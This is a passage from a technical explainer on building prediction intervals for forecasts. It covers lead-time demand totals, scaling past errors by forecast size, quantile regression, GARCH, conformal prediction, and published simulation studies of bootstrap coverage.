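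σ²*h*[1 + α(*h* − 1) + α²(*h* − 1)(2*h* − 1)/6]

With α = 0.3, σ = 10 and a lead time of four periods, total demand has a standard deviation of 29.8 units. Treating the four demands as independent gives only 20. A safety stock calculated from this lower figure to prevent shortages in 95% of lead times does so in about 87%. Snyder and Grose (1996), in *Business Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing*, describe this as a common fault of inventory software and a cause of poor customer service.

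By contrast, adding up the limits of the four separate intervals makes the interval here 43% too wide. This method also made the interval for the two-month total too wide.

Each method can handle totals properly:

- The direct method sums the actual values and the forecasts over each past lead time and records the error or ratio of the total. The overlap between these errors shortens the effective list, as it does for a single distant period.
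- The chained method adds up each simulated path before taking percentiles.
- The scaled method needs the standard deviation of the total, 29.8 in the example, in place of the standard deviation for a single period.

*Victoria's Economic Bulletin* explains that forecasting the total directly requires only one drawn residual per simulated total. For long periods, *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (Chudý, Karmakar and Wu, 2019) adjusts existing methods for aggregated values to improve coverage in small samples.

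An uncertain delivery date adds another source of error. If the lead time follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of four periods and demand is 100 units per period, the formula in *Prediction Distributions and Intervals* gives total demand over the lead time a standard deviation of 203 units, compared with 29.8 for a fixed lead time. At a level of 200, it is about 401. Nearly all of this comes from not knowing how many periods of demand to cover, so the standard deviation is roughly proportional to the level even though the demand model is additive. The chained method can include this uncertainty by drawing a lead time for each path.

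Simulated paths can also be used to estimate probabilities over several periods together. Chatfield points out that when each month of a year has its own 95% interval, the chance that at least one month falls outside its interval is much greater than 5%. If the errors were independent, it would be 46%. Errors that persist from month to month tend to put several months outside in the same year, which reduces that chance. The share of simulated paths that leave the intervals in at least one month gives an estimate of it.

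## Estimating how the size of errors varies

Instead of assuming that the typical size of errors is constant in units or in percent, a forecaster with enough past errors can estimate how it varies. The estimate takes the form of a scale *s*, the typical size of an error in a given case, and the general scheme is:

1. Work out a scale *s* for each past case, using only information available before the outcome.
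2. Divide each past error by its scale to get a scaled error, *z* = (*y* − *f*) / *s*.
3. Draw one scaled error at random, *z*\*, and form *f*_new + *s*_new × *z*\*, where *s*_new is the scale of the new case.
4. Put the scaled error back, repeat many times and take percentiles.

If *s* is the same for every case, it cancels and the result is the additive scheme. If *s* equals the forecast, *z* is the relative error and the result is the multiplicative scheme.

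Suppose a shop has twelve past weekly forecasts, six for quiet weeks and six for busy ones:

| Weeks | Forecast | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | 100 | −14, −11, 0, +3, +7, +15 |
| Busy | 500 | −26, −22, −2, +4, +14, +32 |

The root mean squared error is 10 units in quiet weeks and 20 in busy ones, or 10% and 4% of the forecast, so neither scheme fits. For a new forecast of 800, the full range of errors gives an interval of 774 to 832, and the full range of ratios gives 688 to 920. If the twelve pairs and the new one were exchangeable, either interval would have an average coverage of 11/13, or 85%.

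### Quantile regression as the common form

Quantile regression estimates a chosen percentile of the outcome as a function of predictors. Zaborowski and colleagues use the point forecast as the only predictor, which gives one straight line for each probability *p*:

*q*ₚ = *b*₀ + *b*₁*f*

The fit penalizes an outcome above the line by *p* for each unit of distance and an outcome below it by 1 − *p*. For the 5% line, the penalty per unit is 19 times as large below the line as above it, so the fitted line is low enough that only about 5% of the outcomes lie below it.

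If *b*₁ is fixed at 1, the estimated quantile is the forecast plus a constant. The best constant is the *p*-quantile of the past errors, so this is the additive scheme. If *b*₀ is fixed at 0, the estimated quantile is a multiple of the forecast, as in the multiplicative scheme. The fitted multiple can differ a little from the ordinary quantile of the ratios because the penalty is measured in units, which gives a ratio from a forecast of 500 five times the weight of one from a forecast of 100. The difference disappears in a long record if the ratios have the same distribution at every forecast level.

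Quantile regression also covers cases between purely additive and purely multiplicative errors. If the scale is *a* + *cf* and the scaled errors have quantile *z*ₚ, the outcome's quantile is *f* + (*a* + *cf*)*z*ₚ, a line in *f* with intercept *b*₀ = *az*ₚ and slope *b*₁ = 1 + *cz*ₚ. Because each percentile has its own line, the errors can also become more or less skewed as the forecast grows.

In the shop's data, the 5% line is −11 + 0.97*f* and the 95% line is 10.75 + 1.04*f*. For a forecast of 800 they give 765 to 845.

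The method estimates two coefficients for each limit from the tails, where data are scarcest. With 40 past forecasts, at most two outcomes lie below the 5% line, so replacing one of them can tilt the whole line. Separately fitted lines can also cross. If the lower line is 10 + 0.8*f* and the upper line is −15 + 1.3*f*, they cross at a forecast of 50. At a forecast of 40, the lower limit is 42 and the upper limit is 37. Zaborowski and colleagues sort the quantiles when the limits are out of order, but the sorted interval is only 5 units wide at a forecast of 40 and still has zero width at 50.

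*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* notes that quantile-regression intervals have no coverage guarantee in finite samples. Conformalized quantile regression adds this guarantee by moving both limits outwards or inwards by one constant, chosen from errors on data not used to fit the quantile regressions. The correction is additive because it is the same for every forecast.

### Fitting a scale to the forecast

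A forecaster can also estimate the scale directly and keep one pooled list of scaled errors. In their safety-stock study, Fernández-Palacios and colleagues assume that the average squared error is a straight line in the forecast, which gives

*s* = √(ω + β*f*)

Least squares gives the values of ω and β, neither of which may be negative. In the shop's data the average squared error is 100 at a forecast of 100 and 400 at a forecast of 500, so β = 0.75 and ω = 25. The scale is therefore 10 for a quiet week with a forecast of 100 and 20 for a busy week with a forecast of 500. Dividing each error by its scale gives values from −1.4 to +1.6. At a forecast of 800 the scale is √(25 + 0.75 × 800) = 25, so the interval runs from 800 − 1.4 × 25 = 765 to 800 + 1.6 × 25 = 840.

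The safety-stock study scales differently. It fits a distribution to the unscaled errors, divides by the scale at the product's median forecast, and multiplies by the scale at the new one:

error at the new forecast = past error × *s*(new forecast) / *s*(median forecast)

This is simpler because each product needs only one distribution for all weeks. But the pooled errors mix weeks with small and large noise, so they have heavier tails than errors at any single noise level. In the example, the median forecast is 300 and its scale is 15.8. When the formula applies the +32 error from a forecast of 500 to another forecast of 500, the error becomes +40. Dividing each error by its own scale instead gives +32.

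Squared errors also combine bias with spread, as Fernández-Palacios and colleagues acknowledge. If a product's forecasts are too high only in busy weeks, the fitted scale rises in those weeks even if the noise doesn't, so the interval widens instead of shifting down as it should.

The company in the study set its safety stock as a fixed number of days of forecast sales, which is a multiplicative rule. A test found evidence that the error variance depends on the forecast for 47.1% of the 153 products. The test assumes independent errors, but these errors are overlapping four-week totals, so the true share may be lower. Even where the variance does rise with the forecast, the square-root formula can't reproduce noise proportional to the forecast, because the error scale it gives grows at most with the forecast's square root.

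The power law from the earlier coverage calculations, *s* = *cf*^γ, does allow for it. The steps are:

1. Take the logarithms of the past forecasts and of the absolute errors.
2. Fit a straight line to them. Its slope is the estimate of γ.
3. Divide each error by its forecast raised to the power γ and resample as before. The constant *c* cancels.

Zero has no logarithm, so the quiet week with a perfect forecast would have to be left out or have its error changed. Qu, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Prediction Intervals for Model Averaging*, fit a similar model, in which the log-variance is linear in the predictors, by least squares or maximum likelihood. They warn that a variance model with many predictors can make the intervals noticeably wider.

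A few dozen errors give only a rough estimate of γ. Suppose the errors are normal and the logarithms of 40 past forecasts have a standard deviation of 0.5, so a typical forecast differs from the middle one by a factor of about 1.65. The slope then has a standard error of about 0.35, and an estimate of 0.5 is compatible with both 0 and 1. Maximum likelihood lowers the standard error to about 0.22 if the errors really are normal.

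The linear variance is just as sensitive to a single error. If the busy-week error of +32 had been +64, the fit would set ω to zero, and the scale at a forecast of 800 would rise from 25 to 38. The quiet-week scale would rise from 10 to 13, although no quiet-week error had changed.

### Grouping errors by forecast size

Grouping avoids choosing a formula for the scale:

1. Sort the past forecasts by size and cut them into groups.
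2. Keep a separate list of errors for each group.
3. Find the group that the new forecast belongs to and resample only from its list.

With the shop's weeks in two groups, divided at a forecast of 300, the methods give these intervals, each using the full range of its list:

| New forecast | Additive | Multiplicative | Linear variance | Two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 74 to 132 | 86 to 115 | 86 to 116 | 86 to 115 |
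| 250 | 224 to 282 | 215 to 288 | 230 to 273 | 236 to 265 |
| 500 | 474 to 532 | 430 to 575 | 472 to 532 | 474 to 532 |
| 800 | 774 to 832 | 688 to 920 | 765 to 840 | 774 to 832 |

The grouped and linear-variance intervals agree closely at the two levels in the data, but the grouped ones are less reliable. Each list has only six errors, so even if they are exchangeable with the new error, the range from the smallest to the largest covers the new error with probability 5/7, or 71%. The grouped interval also doubles in width, from 29 to 58 units, as the forecast passes 300.

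A larger example comes from skforecast's *Probabilistic forecasting*, a guide to a Python library, which uses hourly rentals from a bike-sharing system in Washington. The software cuts the forecasts into ten groups and stores at most 200 errors for each. The guide compares three sets of 80% intervals over the last six weeks of 2012:

| Errors resampled | Coverage | Total width |
|---|---|---|
| In-sample residuals | 62.6% | 90,263 |
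| Out-of-sample errors, pooled | 75.5% | 316,413 |
| Out-of-sample errors, ten groups | 84.4% | 284,549 |

Grouping raised coverage by nine points, from about 4.5 points below the 80% target to about 4.5 points above it. It also cut the total width by a tenth, because the pooled intervals were far too wide at night. For one hour with a forecast of 19 users, the pooled interval was −8 to 203 and the grouped one was 6 to 68. The comparison covers a single series and a single test period, and it does not include coverage by forecast size, which grouping should improve.

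The groups here had 114 to 200 errors each. A forecaster with 40 errors and four groups has ten per group, too few for a 90% interval. *Climate-Invariant Conformal Prediction Intervals for Multi-Horizon Solar and Wind Forecasting* (Gangwar, Bains and Brahma, 2026) uses the pooled list whenever a group has fewer than 30 errors. It also shows that grouping by something other than forecast size can be useful. For sunlight, it groups errors by hour of the day, because they behave differently in the morning, at noon and in the evening.

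Another remedy for groups with too few errors is to merge those whose errors have similar distributions, which the R package *pintervals* can do. Each merged group has more errors but covers a wider range of forecasts. In skforecast's example, the top group covers forecasts from 486 to 971 users, and the software resamples the same errors, measured in users, for every forecast in that range.

### Giving similar cases more weight

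Weighting replaces the sharp boundary between groups with a gradual one. Every past error stays on the list, but errors from similar cases have a higher chance of being drawn. In *pintervals*, Randahl and colleagues turn the distance *d* between a past case and the new one into a weight, by default

*w* = exp(−*d*²)

The steps are:

1. Choose what makes cases similar, such as the size of the forecast, and a unit in which to measure the distance.
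2. Calculate each past error's weight, and divide the weights by their sum to get probabilities.
3. Draw errors with those probabilities, add them to the new forecast and take percentiles.

The unit of distance matters as much as the number of groups does. Suppose 40 past forecasts are spaced 10 units apart from 100 to 490, and the unit of distance is 50. A past forecast 50 units from the new one has a weight of 0.37, and one 100 units away has a weight of 0.02. The weighted errors are equivalent to about 12 equally weighted errors when the new forecast is in the middle of the range, and about 7 when it is at the upper end. A larger unit gives substantial weight to more of the past errors, but some of them come from less similar cases.

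Similarity can be measured by more than the forecast. Randahl and colleagues weight errors of voter-turnout predictions by the distance between counties. He and Yang weight errors by the similarity of the predictors. Close matches are rare when there are many predictors, so they let the forecaster calculate the weights from a few important predictors chosen in advance. *Retrieval-Corrected Conformal Prediction for Time Series* (2026) retrieves similar past situations and builds the upper and lower margins separately from their positive and negative errors.

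### Transforming the data

Instead of estimating a scale, a forecaster can look for a transformation that makes all the errors about the same size. Adding errors on the log scale is the multiplicative scheme. The Box–Cox transformation extends this idea to a family:

*w* = (*y*^λ − 1) / λ

with the logarithm taking the place of the formula at λ = 0. At λ = 1 the errors are the additive ones. When noise grows as the forecast to the power γ, choosing λ = 1 − γ makes its size roughly constant on the transformed scale, so count-like noise calls for the square root.

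For example, if a past forecast was 100 and the actual value was 121, their square roots are 10 and 11, so the error on the square-root scale is 1. A new forecast of 400 has a square root of 20, and adding 1 and squaring gives 441. This is an error of +41, compared with +21 under the additive scheme and +84 under the multiplicative scheme. In the shop's data, the square-root method gives an interval of 759 to 841 at a forecast of 800, close to the 765 to 840 from the linear variance.

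The forecaster can transform old forecasts and outcomes without refitting the model that made them. With few errors, however, the estimate of λ is as uncertain as that of γ. Reversing the transformation can also give wrong results when forecasts are small. A forecast of 4 has a square root of 2, and adding an error of −3 gives −1, which squares to +1 when the result should be at or below zero. The simulation has to set negative values to zero before squaring.

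Box–Cox with a free choice of λ needs strictly positive data. For data with negative values, the *residual diagnostics* page in the documentation of Yohou, a forecasting library, recommends the inverse hyperbolic sine, log(*y* + √(*y*² + 1)). It is nearly linear close to zero and nearly logarithmic far from it, so it treats errors as roughly additive for small values and roughly multiplicative for large ones. The result depends on the unit of measurement, because a profit of $500,000 is near zero when measured in millions of dollars (0.5) but far from zero when measured in dollars (500,000).

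### Scales that follow recent errors

None of these methods notices that errors have been unusually large lately, unless the forecaster builds recency into the groups or weights. GARCH models do this. In the most common version, the variance of the next error is

*s*ₜ² = ω + *a* *e*ₜ₋₁² + *b* *s*ₜ₋₁²

where *e*ₜ₋₁ is the latest error and *s*ₜ₋₁ the scale that the model gave it. With ω = 10, *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.7, the long-run standard deviation is 10. After an error of 30 in a period with a scale of 10, the next variance is 10 + 180 + 70 = 260, a scale of 16.1. If no further information arrives, the expected variance moves back towards 100 by a tenth of the remaining distance each period. Ten periods ahead, the scale is 12.7.

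Zaborowski and colleagues turn the scale into an interval by assuming normal errors. Filtered historical simulation combines it with resampling:

1. Fit the GARCH formula to the past errors in time order.
2. Divide each error by the scale that the formula gave for its date.
3. Draw a scaled error and multiply it by the current scale.
4. For a longer horizon, put the simulated error into the formula to get the next period's scale, then draw again.

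If the first draw in the example is −2, the simulated error is −32 and the next scale is 20. A simulated path can therefore have sustained periods of large errors, which independent draws of unscaled errors can't reproduce.

Forecast errors can also keep the same sign from one period to the next. Qu and colleagues' version shifts the centre of the interval by a fraction of the latest error, as well as changing the width.

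This scale responds only after a large error has occurred. If noise is high every December, the formula widens the interval after the first week with a large error, and the interval stays wide in January. Separate lists or scales for known seasons work better in that case.

GARCH also needs a long record. With *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.8, the correlation between one squared error and the next is 0.14, and an estimate of it from 40 errors has a standard error of about 0.16. A few dozen errors therefore aren't enough to reliably distinguish this pattern from constant variance. Zaborowski and colleagues reduce the number of free parameters from three to two by setting ω so that the long-run variance matches that of the past errors.

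Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, divide each error by the spread that the forecasting model reported, fit a GARCH model to the result, and multiply the new interval by both the model's spread and the GARCH scale. Their motivating example is daily bike rentals, for which three large pretrained forecasting models produced 80% intervals. In some stretches of 100 forecasts, these intervals contained fewer than 60% of the outcomes, mainly because errors grew in summer, when demand peaked. A forecaster whose model reports no spread could divide by the point forecast instead, and the GARCH model would then describe how the size of relative errors changes over time.

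They also compare GARCH with quantile tracking, which widens the interval by a fixed step after every miss, regardless of the size of the miss. They prove that after a sufficiently large jump in noise, the first GARCH update comes closer to the right width if the first error after the jump is about as large as the new noise level. This favours GARCH for sudden shocks but doesn't cover slower changes.

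### Conformal prediction with scaled errors

Every estimated scale is partly wrong. Conformal prediction can still guarantee the average coverage, under conditions, by choosing the final margin from the ranks of scaled errors. The reasoning in *Conformal Prediction* (2020), a review of the field, is that an error of a given size is stranger in a case where the forecaster expected accuracy than in one where large errors are normal. The procedure is:

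1. Divide the past cases into two parts and estimate the formula for *s* from the first.
2. For each of the *n* cases in the second part, calculate |*y* − *f*| / *s*.
3. For 90% coverage, take the score whose rank from the bottom is 0.9 × (*n* + 1), rounded up. Call it *k*.
4. The interval is the new forecast plus or minus *k* × *s*_new.

Dewolf and colleagues state that average coverage is at least 90% if the scores are exchangeable, and at most 90% plus 1/(*n* + 1) if there are also no ties. A poor scale harms coverage in particular cases but not this average.

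With 40 past errors, using 20 to fit the scale and 20 to set the margin makes the margin equal to the 19th smallest of 20 scores. Over many such lists of errors, coverage averages 90.5%, with a standard deviation of about 6 percentage points from list to list. Setting the margin from all 40 errors would reduce the standard deviation to 4.6 points, but only with a scale that needs no fitting, such as the forecast itself. Fitting the scale to the same errors that set the margin removes the coverage guarantee and tends to make the interval too narrow, for the same reason that in-sample residuals are too small.

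Gangwar and colleagues calibrate the upper and lower margins separately, each from scaled errors of its own sign, which suits skewed noise. For a 90% interval, each margin can then leave out only 5% of cases, so the method needs at least 19 errors to give finite limits, compared with 9 for a symmetric interval.

For time series, whose errors are seldom exchangeable, Qu and colleagues prove only that coverage approaches the stated probability as the series gets longer, provided the scaled errors settle into a stationary pattern.

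Forecasters often add a small constant to the scales to keep them away from zero. Dewolf and colleagues warn that this distorts the intervals when the true noise is small compared with the constant. Adding 1 to scales of 1 and 10 gives 2 and 11, so the second interval is only 5.5 times as wide as the first, when it should be ten times as wide. Gangwar and colleagues instead raise only the lowest scales to a floor, at roughly the 5th or 6th percentile of the scales in their data.

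The choice of score also trades interval width against local coverage. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) compares scaled errors with a score that also includes the logarithm of the estimated scale. The extra term narrows the intervals where noise is high, which improves efficiency but lowers coverage there. A planner who worries about seasonal peaks would prefer plain scaled errors.

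### Forecasts outside the range already seen

All these methods need an assumption when the new forecast is larger or smaller than any in the record. Grouping uses the errors of the nearest group, so it becomes an additive scheme beyond the last boundary. The fitted formulas extend their curves, and curves that are close within the data can diverge outside it. In the shop's data, the linear variance and quantile regression give intervals 75 and 80 units wide at a forecast of 800, but 117 and 167 units wide at 2,000. The multiplicative interval at 2,000 is 580 units wide.

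The estimated scale also becomes less certain as the forecast moves further from its usual size. With a standard error of 0.35 for γ, the scale is uncertain by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction for a forecast four times the usual size. The intervals don't include this uncertainty, because each method treats its estimated scale as correct.

Weighted resampling can fail without any visible sign. In the example with 40 past forecasts between 100 and 490, a new forecast of 600 is far from all of them, so every weight is tiny. Dividing the weights by their sum hides this, and the error from the forecast of 490 then makes up 62% of the draws. The interval may look precise, but it is based on about two errors.

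A conformal guarantee doesn't help either, because it averages over new cases that resemble the old ones. A forecaster can do better by finding errors at the new level from other products, such as larger ones in the same category, and estimating the scale from all the products together. This assumes that the products share one relationship between forecast and noise. The products in the safety-stock study did not, so the forecaster should check the assumption at levels that several products have reached before relying on it at a level that only one has reached.

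## Simulation experiments

A real series gives only one outcome for each forecast. In a simulation, researchers write the equation that generates the data, so they know the true distribution of the next value. They can produce a thousand possible outcomes from the same starting point and count how many fall inside an interval. They can also start every run at an unusually high level, which a real series may never have reached.

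However, the results hold only for the chosen equation. A method with 90% coverage on simulated data may fail on a sales series whose noise behaves differently. In most of the experiments below, the researchers also fitted a model of the same form as the one that generated the data, which forecasters of real series can't count on doing. None of the experiments includes a lasting change in the process, such as website traffic that triples for good.

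### Past errors against a normal formula

Lee and Scholtes used three processes. In the simplest, each value is 0.85 times the previous one plus noise. In another, each value depends on the last three, with weights of 0.75, −0.40 and 0.20. The remaining process multiplies the previous value by 0.75, adds a new shock and subtracts 0.20 times the previous shock. For each process they did the following:

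1. Generate a series of 120 observations.
2. Fit a model of the right type to every window of 30 observations and record its out-of-sample errors (90 one step ahead and 81 ten steps ahead).
3. Build 80% intervals for up to ten steps ahead.
4. Simulate 1,000 futures from the end of the series and count the share inside each interval.
5. Repeat the whole exercise 1,000 times and average the coverage.

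They compared the additive scheme, which uses the quantiles of the past errors, with two normal intervals. One takes its width from the fitted model's variance formula and the other from the mean and standard deviation of the past errors. The noise was normal, exponential (strongly skewed to the right) or a mixture in which 90% of shocks fall around −1 and 10% around +9. These are the coverages for the 0.85 process:

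| Noise | Steps ahead | Model's formula | Normal interval from past errors | Additive scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1 | 78.7% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Normal | 10 | 74.0% | 73.6% | 73.0% |
| Exponential | 1 | 89.1% | 86.7% | 78.1% |
| Exponential | 10 | 76.1% | 75.7% | 73.5% |
| Mixture | 1 | 89.7% | 88.0% | 76.7% |
| Mixture | 10 | 77.5% | 76.8% | 73.5% |

With skewed noise, the formula's one-step interval covers more than its nominal 80%. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, a normal 80% interval runs from −1.28 to +1.28 around the forecast. Exponential noise never falls below −1, so all the misses are on the upper side. Their probability is 10.2%, so coverage is 89.8%, close to the simulated 89.1%. With the mixture, the normal interval contains almost all of the main cluster and none of the small one, so it covers about 90%.

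More data don't improve the formula's coverage, because the errors are not normal at any sample size, but the additive scheme's coverage moved towards 80% as the series grew longer. The methods differ much less at ten steps ahead, where the error is a weighted sum of ten shocks and its skewness is only 40% of a single shock's.

#### Why coverage falls short of 80%

Part of the shortfall comes from the rule for choosing ranks. With 90 errors, Lee and Scholtes take the 10th and 82nd smallest as limits. If the errors were exchangeable, this range would cover a new error with probability 72/91, or 79.1%. Using the 9th smallest as the lower limit would give 80.2%. With the 81 ten-step errors, the rule gives 78.0%.

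The rest of the ten-step shortfall, about five points, comes largely from the overlap between ten-step errors from neighbouring origins. For the 0.85 process, the 81 errors estimate the average error only about as precisely as 10 independent errors would. The limits therefore vary a lot from series to series, and a limit that is too narrow loses more coverage than one that is too wide by the same amount gains. The formula's interval also falls short, because estimates of the 0.85 weight from short series are too low on average, so the model underestimates how long shocks persist.

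When the formula's assumptions hold, its coverage is about as accurate on average as the additive scheme's and varies much less between series. With normal noise, the reported standard errors imply that the additive scheme's one-step coverage had a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points across the 1,000 series, compared with 3.5 points for the formula. Ten steps ahead, the standard deviations were 16 and 7 points.

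Lee and Scholtes also tested an interval built from the quantiles of the series itself, without any forecast. One step ahead, its average coverage was 75.6%, not much worse than the additive scheme's. But the standard deviation of coverage across series was about 26 percentage points, because the interval stays in the same place when the latest value is unusually high or low.

A longer window gives better forecasts but leaves fewer errors to resample. With 120 observations, a window of 20 leaves 91 ten-step forecast errors and a window of 60 leaves 51. Windows of 20 to 30 observations gave reasonable coverage at this sample size.

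### A wrong forecasting model

Forecasters can easily choose the wrong model. When Lee and Scholtes applied a standard selection criterion to their simulated series, it chose the right number of past values for 72% of the series from the 0.85 process and 53% of those from the three-value process. A standard test could not rule out a random walk for about 70% of the series from the 0.85 process, although that process is not a random walk.

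They therefore repeated the experiment with deliberately wrong models and normal noise. These are the coverages of the 80% intervals:

| True process | Forecasting model | Formula, 1 step | Additive, 1 step | Formula, 10 steps | Additive, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 process | Three past values instead of one | 78.1% | 77.7% | 74.3% | 73.8% |
| 0.85 process | Random walk | 79.6% | 78.2% | 91.6% | 76.3% |
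| Random walk | Stationary, one past value | 78.3% | 77.5% | 67.5% | 71.2% |
| 0.75 process with a past shock | Exponential smoothing | 79.2% | 78.6% | 89.0% | 77.8% |
| 0.85 process | Right model, forecast raised by 1 | 59.5% | 78.2% | 68.7% | 74.1% |

A few unnecessary past values in the model do little harm, but a constant bias does far more. Raising every forecast by 1, which is one standard deviation of the noise, centres the formula's interval too high and lowers its one-step coverage to about 60%. The past errors average about −1, so the additive scheme moves the interval back down. At ten steps the formula does better, because the same bias is small compared with the larger errors.

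The formula assumes that the variance of the forecast error grows in proportion to the horizon, as it does in a random walk. In the 0.85 process the variance levels off because shocks fade, so the formula's ten-step interval is about 37% too wide. The additive scheme instead uses the errors of past ten-step forecasts.

The additive scheme's 76.3% coverage is an average over all starting values, and coverage can vary widely among them. In a calculation for a long record, a nominal 80% interval around the random-walk forecast covers about 90% of outcomes ten steps ahead when the latest value is at the mean of the series. When the latest value is two standard deviations above the mean, coverage is about 51%, because the series tends to fall back while the forecast stays high. The noise in this example has the same size at every level, so the uneven coverage comes from the forecast, which is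 too high when the series is high and too low when it is low. Rescaling the errors would not correct this.

With 95% intervals, the additive scheme's advantage over the formula was somewhat smaller. With 80% intervals, the additive scheme reached the target in only one of the seven experiments with wrong models, when a moving average was used to forecast one step ahead (82.9%). Its lowest coverage was 71%, compared with 67.5% for the formula, when a stationary model was used to forecast a random walk ten steps ahead.

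These experiments test robustness to a wrong distribution or a wrong model. They can't help a forecaster choose between the additive and multiplicative schemes, because the size of the noise doesn't depend on the level of the series in any of the processes. The series also vary around zero, so about half of the forecasts are negative and the multiplicative scheme doesn't apply.

### Refitting the model or keeping it fixed

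Experiments on residual bootstraps mostly ask how much coverage improves when the simulation includes the uncertainty in the model's parameters. Pascual, Romo and Ruiz, in *Effects of parameter estimation on prediction densities*, generated 1,000 series in which each value is 0.7 times the previous one, plus a new shock, minus 0.3 times the previous shock. They compared the normal formula with a bootstrap that keeps the fitted parameters fixed and one that refits the model to each simulated past. The bootstraps used 999 simulated futures per series. These are the coverages one step ahead:

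| Noise | Target | Observations | Normal formula | Fixed parameters | Refitted parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 25 | 92.7% | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| Normal | 95% | 100 | 94.5% | 93.7% | 94.0% |
| Heavy-tailed | 80% | 25 | 82.0% | 74.1% | 78.8% |
| Heavy-tailed | 80% | 100 | 86.1% | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| Exponential | 95% | 25 | 93.0% | 89.5% | 93.3% |
| Exponential | 95% | 100 | 94.4% | 93.1% | 94.9% |

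Refitting raises coverage by two to five percentage points with 25 observations and by at most two with 100. In a monthly seasonal model with ten years of data (120 observations) and normal noise, it makes almost no difference to coverage one step ahead (95.3% against 95.1%).

With heavy-tailed noise, the formula's coverage moves away from its 80% target as the series grows. The noise follows a *t* distribution with three degrees of freedom, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1. Most values are close to zero, but a few are very large. About 89% of them fall between −1.28 and +1.28, so coverage gets closer to 89% as the estimate of the standard deviation improves.

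With exponential noise and 100 observations, the normal formula's coverage is again close to the target, at 94.4%, but all of its misses are above the upper limit. The refitted bootstrap misses 2.0% of outcomes below its interval and 3.1% above. A planner who sets stock from the formula's upper limit has a 5.6% risk of running out, more than twice the intended 2.5%.

Pascual and colleagues also found that it matters whether errors are added or subtracted. One textbook bootstrap interval subtracts the simulated errors from the forecast instead of adding them. This makes no difference if the errors are symmetric, but with exponential noise and 100 observations it reverses the skew and reduces coverage from 94.9% to 87.4%, with every miss above the upper limit. The same mistake can happen with past errors if one person records them as forecast minus actual and another adds them to the new forecast.

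Coverage also depended on the estimation method. For a series that needed differencing twice, with exponential noise and 25 observations, the refitted bootstrap covered 91.0% with least squares and 93.2% with least absolute deviations, which gives large errors less weight.

### Leave-one-out errors and noise that depends on the latest value

*Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap* has the clearest simulation in which the size of the noise changes. It compares two processes. In one, the next value is log(*x*² + 1) plus noise of constant size, where *x* is the latest value. In the other, the next value is

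sin(*x*) + ε√(0.5 + 0.25*x*²)

where ε is standard normal noise. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.71 when the latest value is 0 and 1.22 when it is 2. The bootstrap estimates a curve for the expected next value and, for the noise, another curve for its size. The table gives coverage one step ahead over 5,000 runs, next to an interval that uses the true model. The standard error of each figure is at most about half a percentage point.

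| Errors resampled | Curves | Constant noise, 50 obs. | Constant noise, 200 obs. | Changing noise, 50 obs. | Changing noise, 200 obs. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residuals | Fixed | 89.1% | 93.6% | 84.4% | 91.3% |
| Leave-one-out errors | Fixed | 92.3% | 94.3% | 90.3% | 93.5% |
| Residuals | Refitted | 90.6% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 90.9% |
| Leave-one-out errors | Refitted | 93.6% | 94.7% | 93.4% | 93.2% |
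| True model | | 94.7% | 95.1% | 94.2% | 94.8% |

With 50 observations, replacing residuals with leave-one-out errors raises coverage more than refitting the curves does. In the process with changing noise, this replacement adds about six percentage points, whether the curves are fixed or refitted. Coverage also starts lower in that process because two curves, instead of one, must be estimated from the 50 observations.

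The intervals with the best coverage are also much wider. With changing noise and 50 observations, the refitted intervals with leave-one-out errors are on average 39% wider than those of the true model. The fixed-curve intervals with leave-one-out errors are 18% wider than the true model's, but their coverage is four percentage points lower, so some of their extra width must be in situations that don't need it.

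The table doesn't show where the misses occur, because each figure averages over all starting values. According to a calculation from the process, a constant margin that ignores the changing noise altogether and has 95% coverage on average would cover about 99% of outcomes when the latest value is 0 and about 85% when it is 2.

Scaling by the forecast would not solve this. The forecast is the sine of the latest value, so latest values of 3 and 0.14 both give a forecast of 0.14, but the noise has a standard deviation of 1.66 in the first case and 0.71 in the second. The multiplicative scheme handles only noise that depends on the level of the forecast, and noise can depend on the state of the series without depending on that level.

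The smoothness of the estimated curve also affects coverage for forecasts several steps ahead. The curve at each point is an average over nearby past values, and the bandwidth sets how near they must be. With 200 observations from the process with changing noise, halving the bandwidth raised the simplest bootstrap's five-step coverage from 92.4% to 94.4% but lowered its one-step coverage from 91.3% to 90.4%.

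Pan and Politis had earlier used the same sine process for one-step forecasts in *Bootstrap prediction intervals for linear, nonlinear, and nonparametric autoregressions*. According to *Multi-step ahead prediction intervals for non-parametric autoregressions via bootstrap*, their intervals, which add simulated forecast errors to the forecast, had better coverage and width than intervals built from percentiles of simulated future values.

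Wu and Politis ran similar tests on seven nonlinear processes, where the forecaster knows the equations but not the parameters. They aimed for 95% coverage and used 5,000 runs with 50, 100 or 400 observations. With 50 observations, the simplest bootstrap covered only about 85% of outcomes five steps ahead in one process and 89% in another. Leave-one-out errors improved on ordinary residuals in every comparison at that length. With 400 observations, the refitted intervals were competitive with those from the true model.

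In one of the seven processes, the noise shrinks as the series moves away from zero, so it would be wrong to assume that noise grows with the level. The standard deviation of the noise is 0.5 when the latest value is 0 and 0.18 when it is 1.

Both sets of simulations probably make the bootstrap look slightly better than it is. Short series sometimes give parameter estimates that make the simulated future explode, and Wu and Politis reran the simulation whenever a prediction was abnormally large or small. For the estimated curves, they capped extreme values and replaced unusable ones with the mean or median of the series. A forecaster with a single short series can use such caps but can't draw a new series.

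### Multiplicative error models

Perera and Silvapulle simulated nonnegative series in which each value is its expected value times a random ratio. In one design, the expected value is 0.2 plus 0.1 times the previous value plus 0.7 times the previous expected value. In another, the expected value responds differently to small and large shocks. The ratios followed exponential, Weibull, Burr or generalized gamma distributions. For each of 1,000 simulated series, they built prediction intervals two and four steps ahead from 1,000 bootstrap replicates.

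Coverage was close to the target in all cases. The paper also compared each limit with the true quantile, estimated from 100,000 simulated outcomes. Even a few steps ahead, the limits could vary noticeably from series to series when the parameter estimates varied little.

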